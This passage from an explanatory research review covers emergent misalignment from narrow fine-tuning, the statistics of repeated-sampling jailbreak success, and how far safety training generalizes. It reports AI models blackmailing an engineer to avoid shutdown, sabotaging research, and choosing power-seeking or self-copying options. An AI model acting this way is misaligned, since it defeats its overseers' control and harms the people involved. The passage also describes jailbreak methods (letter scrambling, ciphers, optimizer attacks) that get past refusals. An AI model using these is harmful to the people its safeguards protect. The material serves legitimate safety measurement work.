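Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the model now shows the behavior every time, and a negative score means it has improved. The division makes behaviors with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a modest rise look large. For example, Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, gave deceptive answers to about 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning. Its rate rose by 12 percentage points on average, and its score was 0.425.

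Across the datasets and behaviors, the mean score was 0.233 for models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for their matched controls. The controls were trained on the same prompts, so the content of the answers must explain most of the difference. One exception was the secure-code control for Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, which scored 0.275. Fine-tuning on code in general may therefore account for part of that model's score after training on insecure code.

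Ministral was also the most susceptible model, with a mean of 0.565 over the 13 datasets. Its scores on tests of general ability fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B was the least susceptible, at 0.001. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have had little effect on this model because their method left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged. Susceptibility was not clearly related to model size.

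The researchers also gave all 104 fine-tuned versions the original eight questions. The resulting rates followed the mean EMERGE score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean an identical order), but were much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of versions with the same eight-question rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The largest differences were most often in deception.

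Training could also change a model's behavior even when its misalignment rate on the eight questions was zero. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 and raised the deception score by 0.31. Profiles differed less among the few versions with high rates, possibly because those models misbehaved so often that there was little room to differ.

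The details of these profiles are less certain than the overall pattern. The two judges agreed only moderately with the single human annotator, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and at 0.3 for CBRN weapons. The researchers also fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so they cannot say how much a profile would vary between training runs. However, changing the thresholds barely altered the order of the models.

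### Two meanings of "broad"

A model can be broadly misaligned because it misbehaves often or because it misbehaves in many ways. The eight-question rate is a reasonably good measure of how often a model misbehaves. The EMERGE scores for three models, averaged over the datasets, show how the frequency and variety of misbehavior can diverge.

| Behavior | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
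|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.730 | 0.262 | 0.001 |
| Sycophancy | 0.438 | 0.173 | 0.011 |
| Deception | 0.641 | 0.334 | 0.425 |
| Dangerous content | 0.643 | 0.088 | 0.032 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.462 | 0.244 | 0.066 |
| Abusive content | 0.644 | 0.191 | 0.046 |
| Discrimination | 0.698 | 0.170 | 0.014 |
| CBRN weapons | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| Overall mean | 0.565 | 0.197 | 0.079 |

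Ministral's misalignment is broad in both senses. Qwen3 32B has much smaller increases, but they extend to all eight behaviors. Most of Gemma's low overall score comes from deception, where its increase is larger than Qwen's. Gemma would therefore look worse than Qwen on a test made up mostly of deception items, and almost unaffected on a test without any.

Models with a larger increase in one behavior usually had larger increases in the others. When the researchers compared how different models responded to the same dataset, a single shared pattern accounted for 77.5% of the variation, with deception and CBRN weapons fitting it least well. This supports the idea that narrow fine-tuning can cause a general change, and it helps explain why eight questions can capture the overall size of that change.

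How far misalignment generalizes also depends on what counts as a separate domain. The critic who compared the selected and pre-registered questions argued that the evidence shows less generalization across domains than the name "emergent misalignment" suggests. Insecure code is very different from conversation, and training on it often led to misalignment rates of only about 5% in conversation. The much higher rates in later work on open models came from training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, where both the training and the test consisted of people asking questions in English, often for advice. On this view, misalignment spreads easily from one kind of advice to another but only weakly between domains that differ more.

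One of the researchers behind the bad-advice datasets replied that the team uses "domain" to mean a subject. In that sense, a model that learns to recommend the wrong vitamin and then tells users to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband has generalized far. The researcher also cited OpenAI work in which training a model to cheat on tasks made it more likely to deceive people and sabotage oversight. The critic still considered bad advice a much narrower category than one that includes both insecure code and murder, and doubted that the two of them could settle the matter.

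EMERGE gives each of them some support. In its discrimination items, the model is asked which of two people fits a stereotype, when the text gives no basis for choosing. These items aren't requests for advice, yet the mean discrimination score was 0.236 after training on bad answers, compared with −0.007 for the controls. Most of the 13 datasets consist of wrong advice or wrong answers, so misalignment can spread from these to a different kind of task. But the zero rate for insecure code on the eight questions fits the critic's view that misalignment does not spread easily from code to conversation, at least for the models in this study. It spread this way much more often in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though their best-known rates come from the eight selected questions.

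## How average rates and worst-case rates are related mathematically

Average failure rates and any-of-N attack success rates both depend on each prompt's elicitation probability. Anyone who knows how this probability varies across prompts can calculate both rates and see how much a gap between two models depends on which rate is used.

### One prompt, many attempts

Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it is a failure. If the answers are independent, the chance of no failure in N answers is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

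1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.9% after 1,000.

Across a set of prompts, the average rate is the mean of p, and ASR@N is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^N. Models with the same average rate can have very different ASR@N. The imaginary model that always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others has an average rate of 0.1%, and so does a model with a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt. After 1,000 attempts at each prompt, the first model's attack success rate is still 0.1%, while the second's is 63%. But the first model does worse if a researcher looks for the single worst prompt, because it fails on that prompt every time, while the second model fails on each prompt only 0.1% of the time.

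The third premise of the argument from measurement was that moving from a mean to a maximum raises measured failure in any model. This is nearly true for repeated sampling, where ASR@N rises with N unless every p is exactly 0 or 1. If m is the mean of p, ASR@N cannot exceed 1 − (1 − m)^N, and it equals this limit only when every prompt has the same p. When p varies between prompts, ASR@N is lower, because further attempts at an easy prompt add nothing once one attempt has succeeded.

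The ceiling is the chance of at least one failure when each of the N attempts uses a fresh prompt drawn at random. The average rate is therefore enough to predict the chance that a varied stream of questions will produce a failure. To predict an attacker's chance of success from repeating one request, we also need to know how p varies.

### The Beta model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The curve's height at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and the distribution's mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply toward p = 0, which represents a large group of prompts on which the model almost never fails.

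Call a prompt unbroken if it has not yet produced a failure. The expected share of unbroken prompts after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over the distribution. Multiplying the Beta curve by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the result is another Beta curve except for its scaling constant. The average is the ratio of the two constants:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)].

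Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the formula simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α). When α is 0.2, about 63% of the unbroken prompts remain unbroken after each tenfold increase. The other parameter, β, affects only the constant C.

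The prompts with the smallest p determine this growth because the others are broken early. After 100 attempts, the chance that a prompt is still unbroken is 0.003% if p is 10%, 37% if p is 1%, and 90% if p is 0.1%. Roughly, the prompts that remain after N attempts are those with p below 1/N, so the next increase in the attack success rate depends on how many prompts have p just below 1/N. The average rate depends mostly on the prompts with large p, so it is a poor guide to how the attack success rate grows later.

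The result does not depend on the exact Beta shape. On any single prompt, the chance of avoiding failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but averages over many prompts had followed a much slower power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p itself behaves like a power law near zero. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, was an exception consistent with this theory. It failed on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so it had no large group of prompts with tiny p, and its failure rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

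### Forecasts, and two attacks that change places

The jailbreak data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, in which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled, recapitalized and otherwise altered the letters of 159 harmful requests, up to 10,000 times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once, and with 78% within 10,000 variations. When the researchers resampled the prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. A jailbreak found this way is therefore often a prompt with a moderate p that happened to produce a harmful answer when it was sampled.

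Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the final success rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high.

Feng and colleagues tried to forecast the same kind of growth from fewer attempts. Their method, SABER, first fits α to the number of successes on each request, then extends the measured success rate at n attempts to a larger number N:

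ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The test of SABER covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. It used 10,000 attempts at each request to find the true curve of success rate against number of attempts. From only 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true success probability p, had a mean error of 12.04 points. That method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, but 100 unsuccessful attempts only rule out large values of p.

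SABER's largest error in this test was about 6 points. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only 9 of the 12 combinations, so the evidence that the forecasts work is stronger than the evidence that p follows that distribution.

In the same experiments, which of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini works better depends on the number of attempts. One, ADV-LLM, is a language model trained to write text that gets a harmful request past a model's safeguards. The other makes random changes to the letters of the request. On a single attempt, ADV-LLM has the higher success rate, about 27% compared with 15% according to the fitted distributions. By 15 attempts the random changes have the higher rate, and at 1,000 they reach 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM has the smaller α (0.16, compared with 0.37), which means it succeeds easily on some requests and almost never on many others.

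Both attacks here get the same number of attempts, unlike in the comparison of one answer with the best of 392, but their ranking still depends on that number. The speed of growth also depends on the judge. For random letter changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other.

### A twentyfold gap on three scales

Suppose that p follows Beta(0.2, 19.8) for model A and Beta(0.2, 0.8) for model B. The models and distributions are invented, but their average failure rates are close to measured ones. Model A's average of 1% is close to the single-attempt rate for a well-defended chatbot under jailbreak attack, and model B's average of 20% is close to the rate for the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on the eight selected questions. The exact formula gives the following results.

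| Attempts per prompt | A: at least one failure | B: at least one failure | B's failure rate ÷ A's | A's unbroken share ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8% | 46% | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 30% | 66% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 78% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 86% | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Three correct ways of comparing the same two models show different changes in the gap between them as attempts increase. The ratio of B's failure rate to A's falls from twenty after one attempt to nearly one after 1,000, which could suggest that the method of measurement produced most of the gap. The ratio of unbroken prompts suggests the opposite, because A has 1.2 times as many as B after one attempt and 2.1 times as many after 1,000. The difference between the failure rates first grows from 19 percentage points to 38, then shrinks to 15.

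The ratio of failure rates has to shrink in this example because both rates approach 100% and neither can exceed it. Two models can therefore have similar worst-case scores even if they are otherwise very different. High attack success rates for both a safety-trained model and a misaligned one are not enough on their own to establish whether the models differ much.

The number of attempts is a more natural scale for how hard a model is to break. B fails on 20% of prompts after one attempt, and A needs about 40 attempts per prompt to reach the same rate. To match B's rate after 100 attempts, A needs about 4,100. By this measure, A stays about 40 times harder to break as the number of attempts grows.

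These patterns depend on two assumptions in the example. The first is that both models have the same α. If their values differed, their curves could cross, as those of the two attacks did. The second is that every prompt has a p above zero, which follows from using a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some share of the prompts can never produce a failure. If that were true of half of A's prompts and none of B's, A's rate would level off at 50%, and the ratio of failure rates would approach 2 instead of 1.

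### Harmful requests repeated 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five real safety-trained models without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer to each request by choosing the model's most likely word at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful in any of 10,000 |
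|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two Llama models behave much like A and B. The gap in harmful answers shrinks from tenfold to 1.3-fold, while the ratio of unbroken requests grows from 1.2 to about 50. The figure of 50 is very uncertain because only one or two requests remained unbroken for the smaller model.

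For Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, however, repeated sampling widened the gap, even as a ratio of failure rates. Llama's rate is 1.6 times Phi-4's with one answer and 2.7 times with 10,000, when the rates are 74% and 27%. The one-answer rates reflect only about five failed requests for Llama and three for Phi-4, and a judge has many chances to flag a harmless answer among 10,000, but the final difference is too large to dismiss easily. Moving toward the worst case raises each model's measured failure rate but doesn't always bring models closer together, so the contrast between safety and misalignment need not shrink either.

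Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut based on importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

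In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models by training the altered version instead. Both methods estimate p for a fixed prompt, but a small change to the prompt can matter more than repeating it thousands of times. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. The paraphrases were not meant as attacks, yet p often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful paraphrase.

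### From a sample of prompts to the worst of many

When p varies this much between prompts, a small test may miss the prompts with the highest p. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a random sample of prompts to estimate the highest p in a much larger set. Specifically, it estimates an extreme quantile, the value of p that only one prompt in n exceeds. For n = 100,000, this is roughly the highest p that a developer should expect among 100,000 prompts.

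The researchers first measure p for each prompt in a sample of, say, 1,000. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples, gives reasons to expect these points to lie near a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to rarer prompts.

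The straight line means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of 0.03% and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1.8%, so −log p falls from 8 to 4. The method would then predict a −log p of 2 (p = 14%) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 (p = 37%) for the worst of 100,000. These higher probabilities could not be inferred from any single prompt among the first 1,000, since none has a p above 1.8%.

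Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that another model had written to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all these settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

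Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test that used repeated sampling, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would have a p above 0.5.

The method also works for misaligned behavior that doesn't depend on a harmful request. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for an application. Then they asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had brought that probability to 0.5. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect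 what a model does in open-ended use. The method measures refusal failures and misaligned choices in the same way, by the expected p of the worst of n prompts.

Angell and colleagues combined this approach with their own estimates of p. They used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a prompt above a given level of risk, and their predictions were close. They split the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had wordings in both groups. This makes the task easier than predicting a model's behavior on new subjects.

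### Evidence against a fixed power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the attack success rate follows a power law. Under a power law, the exponent should settle at a constant value. Biroli attacked small Qwen models with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and it never leveled off. The failure to level off is stronger evidence against a power law than the early rise, because the Beta formula also predicts a low exponent at first.

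Biroli proposes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. This distribution has fewer prompts with extremely small p than a Beta distribution does, so the last prompts break sooner. Using data from the first 100 variations, this model predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models tested. The main judge in these experiments was unreliable. A human reviewer found only 14% of the answers it flagged from one model to be harmful. Biroli's model still forecast better than the Beta model with a stricter judge.

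A finite set of prompts adds a further distortion. Once attacks have succeeded on every prompt but the hardest, the average depends only on that prompt, and the share of prompts still unbroken falls exponentially. Biroli suggests that this explains earlier reports of exponential growth. The far end of a growth curve may therefore reflect one prompt in the benchmark rather than the model's general behavior.

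For models A and B, the objection affects the ratio of unbroken prompts more than the ratio of attempts needed. If the logarithm of p followed a bell curve of the same width for both models, the ratio of unbroken prompts would keep growing instead of settling at 2.1. But if A's p were 40 times lower than B's on every prompt, A would need about 40 times as many attempts as B whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the probabilities were small.

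### Attackers that change the distribution

All these calculations assume that every attempt comes from the same distribution of prompts and answers. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts breaks this assumption, because p changes as the prompts improve. Biroli says the mathematical model does not cover attacks that refine a prompt step by step, such as GCG. Jones and colleagues likewise did not study attackers who adapt to the language model.

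Changing the prompts may even change the form of the growth curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding adversarial text to the prompt could turn slow, polynomial growth in the attack success rate into exponential growth. If that isn't merely an effect of a small prompt set, as Biroli suspects, a curve measured on plain requests could badly underestimate how fast an attacker will succeed with modified ones.

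Many attacks combine optimization with repeated sampling. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat these as two separate uses of a limited computing budget. They found that many common ways of optimizing a prompt hardly changed how harmful the answers were, and that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The formulas for repeated sampling can account for the gain from sampling, but they don't predict how much a better optimizer would achieve.

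Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red teaming finds extreme cases by shifting the prompts toward those that cause failures, so it no longer shows how probable those cases are under the original distribution. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of prompt.

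Results from two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, show how far an optimizer can depart from a growth curve. A researcher could have used the older version's attempts against Claude Opus 5 to forecast how that version would do with another thousand tries, but not to forecast that a retrained version would break every scenario.

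## Safety training measured by average rates on unfamiliar prompts

Researchers can measure how safety training generalizes with the same kind of average they use for emergent misalignment. They train a model to behave well on one set of prompts, then measure its average rate of bad answers on a different set, chosen without checking which prompts make the model fail. If safety training generalizes narrowly even on average, the rate should drop on the first set and barely change on the second.

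Prompts can differ from the training data by covering a new subject, putting the model in a new situation (such as acting on its own instead of answering a user), or expressing a familiar request in a new form. The results depend heavily on the type of difference.

### Near-copies of the test and advice about dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment because the model acts as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behavior away. Its main test averages results over three scenarios, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude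 Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time.

Nearly all of that model's safety training was conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that this training had left a gap, and that in the test scenarios the model fell back on its pretraining data, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, it misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The first result therefore supports the skeptics of safety training, because the tests showed without a jailbreak that the training had failed to carry over from chatting to taking actions.

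The researchers first tried training on near-copies of the test. They generated about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes) in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new answers by telling the model writing them to think carefully about ethics and openness, and deleted that instruction before training. The assistant still resisted in every transcript, but it more often explained its values. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and expanding the dataset to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

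Training on near-copies of the three scenarios brought the average rate of misalignment on them close to zero, but it did not reduce misalignment in a held-out automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Anthropic had used such near-copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from the training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audit. An average rate measures generalization only if the test prompts are unlike the training prompts, no matter how many answers are sampled.

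The researchers' best dataset looked much less like the test. The user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model has no tools. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act more often without human approval. The model replies with careful advice in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test result as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misbehavior score of the models compared in the audit.

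In the last step of producing the training data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. Without this step, the misalignment rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%. Someone who had tried only the unrevised answers would have concluded that training on good advice hardly generalizes to good conduct. How far safety training generalizes therefore depends partly on the data. The same is true of misalignment, since training on insecure code generalizes differently from training on bad medical advice.

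This comes closest so far to testing Evans's forecast that narrow good training would spread much as narrow bad training does, and it supports the forecast. But Anthropic was testing its own methods on its own models. The three scenarios are also not a random sample of an agent's work, just as the eight questions are not a random sample of ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out other scenarios in which Claude would act harmfully.

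### Documents that describe good behavior

The advice data consists of conversations, but developers can also train a model on documents about how AI systems should behave. This step, called alignment midtraining, comes after most of pretraining and before fine-tuning. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results.

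The most favorable results come from a variant that uses a model spec, a document that sets out the intended behavior and the reasons for it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before fine-tuning, they trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The copies generalized differently because they had learned different reasons for the same preferences. The first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

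They then tested the method on agentic misalignment. After midtraining and fine-tuning on simple one-reply conversations, the misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written-out reasoning, lowered it only to 48% and 14%. With far more fine-tuning data, fine-tuning alone did as well as the combined method on Qwen3-32B, and both rates approached zero. The test probes self-preservation and the temptation to let ends justify means, both of which the spec discusses. The midtraining documents had therefore prepared the models for the subject, although the situation was unfamiliar.

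OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much weaker effects. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 fictional documents in which an AI chooses the good action and another on the same number in which an AI chooses the bad one. The third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

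On multiple-choice questions closely related to the training documents, the three versions scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less related. On most chat tests, including one for emergent misalignment, the version trained on good documents and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests of agentic tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly.

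This experiment compared good and bad training using the same kind of document, the same amount of text and the same tests. The effects of both faded with distance from the training material. When an AI's misconduct appeared in stories and news reports instead of in the model's own answers, its effects spread no further than those of good conduct, so harmful content does not spread widely merely because it is harmful. This result contradicts the favorable one less than it seems to, because Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that midtraining fell far short without suitable fine-tuning.

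Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined the effect of less helpful later training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading jobs to ships' crews. Some models read documents about a charter that allocates work by fixed rules regardless of price, and others read about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments for which both policies give the same crew, and tested them on assignments for which the policies give different crews.

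A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The reverse experiment cut the profit-seeking model's rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, even though it now mostly chose the cheapest crew.

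Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on assignments that required only some of the charter's rules, then tested compliance with the others. Giving the models documents about the charter before fine-tuning raised compliance with these other rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Google model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing an AI applying them. In another experiment, with an invented programming language, compliance with rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate fell during fine-tuning.

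These results may not extend to ordinary safety training. Most come from a single training run, and the charter's rules are arbitrary. Preferring the crew with the fewest jobs this year doesn't imply that ties should go to the crew that has waited longest. Refusing to help with fraud and refusing to help with poisoning have more in common, and much of the text in pretraining data links them.

### Harm categories with little training data

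Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested safety training with ordinary harmful requests. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals other people had removed. These models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers trained each model on about 7,400 prompts, each paired with a safe answer and a harmful one. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes the safe answer more likely relative to the harmful one.

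They then sorted the prompts in the training data and in three safety benchmarks by type of harm. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the benchmark prompts. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests in these categories, compared with 16.5% in the others.

The training therefore worked less well where it had few examples, but it still worked. If the harmful-answer rate in the thinly covered categories started anywhere between 73% and 94%, training removed more than half of the harmful answers there. The models had already been through safety training before their refusals were removed, so some of this reduction may be a return of earlier refusal behavior, which would make the new training seem to generalize more widely than it did.

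The amount of training data in a category was also a poor guide to the result in that category.

| Type of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

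The models never gave a harmful answer about child sexual abuse, although fewer than 1% of the training prompts concerned it. They did worst on campaigning and professional advice, where harmful requests are harder to tell from acceptable ones. Refusal may generalize well to flagrant harms but poorly to debatable ones. That would fit Andréoletti's view that the rule against obvious and serious harm should generalize if any rule does, though he denies that it has.

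Kumar and colleagues' own method uses the same data but presents it in three stages, roughly from easy to hard. It lowered the harmful rate to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others. The gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 3, but the ratio between the two rates barely changed. The method also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%, so the average case and the searched case both improved. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with human annotators on 14 of 200 answers, and 13 of those were harmful answers it had missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher than reported.

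### The same request in a cipher

These tests all change what the prompt is about or what the model has to do. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, changed only how the text is written. Their results are the strongest evidence that the narrowness of safety training shows up even without a search for bad cases.

The main transformation is a simple substitution cipher, in which a fixed codebook replaces each character with another. At first, the models scored zero on every task written in the cipher. The researchers taught it to some models by fine-tuning and to others by putting examples in the prompt. They then gave each model the same questions in plain text and in cipher, and decoded the cipher answers before scoring them. They measured usefulness with science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, and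 safety with 100 harmful requests. If safety depended on the meaning of a request, it should have carried over to the cipher about as well as usefulness did.

| Fine-tuned model | Science questions correct, plain → cipher | Harmful answers, plain → cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, harmless examples only | 69.7% → 72.7% | 1.7% → 40.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.3% → 72.3% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.7% → 65.0% | 18.7% → 69.7% |
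| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% → 68.3% | 3.7% → 67.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% → 68.7% | 80.3% → 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.0% → 90.0% | 13.3% → 74.3% |

The top row is the most informative because the fine-tuning data in every other row included some harmful examples in cipher, so the high rates there partly reflect direct training on harmful material. The Llama model in the top row learned the cipher entirely from harmless examples. It answered science questions as well in cipher as in plain text, but gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the requests in cipher and 1.7% in plain text. When the researchers sorted its cipher answers from one run, 41% complied, 10% refused and 49% were unclear.

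Models did not always stay useful in cipher. Qwen's score on mathematics problems, for example, fell from 75.0% in plain text to 4.7% in cipher. Mistral showed no drop in safety because it already answered most harmful requests in plain text.

Commercial models that learned the cipher from examples in the prompt varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash remained almost as useful, but its harmful rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from zero to 12.0%. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with 1% of the requests and usually refused in plain English, apparently dropping the cipher. These figures also reflect any filters the companies apply, so they do not measure how far each model's own training generalized.

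The cipher affected more than refusals. In cipher, Gemini agreed with a user's stated opinion against the reference answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% in plain text. It picked the stereotyped answer to questions that the text leaves open 15.7% of the time in cipher, compared with 2.0% in plain text. Both rates also rose for GPT-4.1 mini.

The top row has another possible explanation. Every cipher example that Llama saw had a helpful answer, so the model may have learned to always comply with prompts in cipher. Fine-tuning would then have overridden its safety training for those prompts, and the safety training might have carried over if the model had learned the cipher some other way. The low harmful rate in plain text shows that fine-tuning did not damage safety in general, but it does not rule out this explanation.

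### Translations, images and several turns

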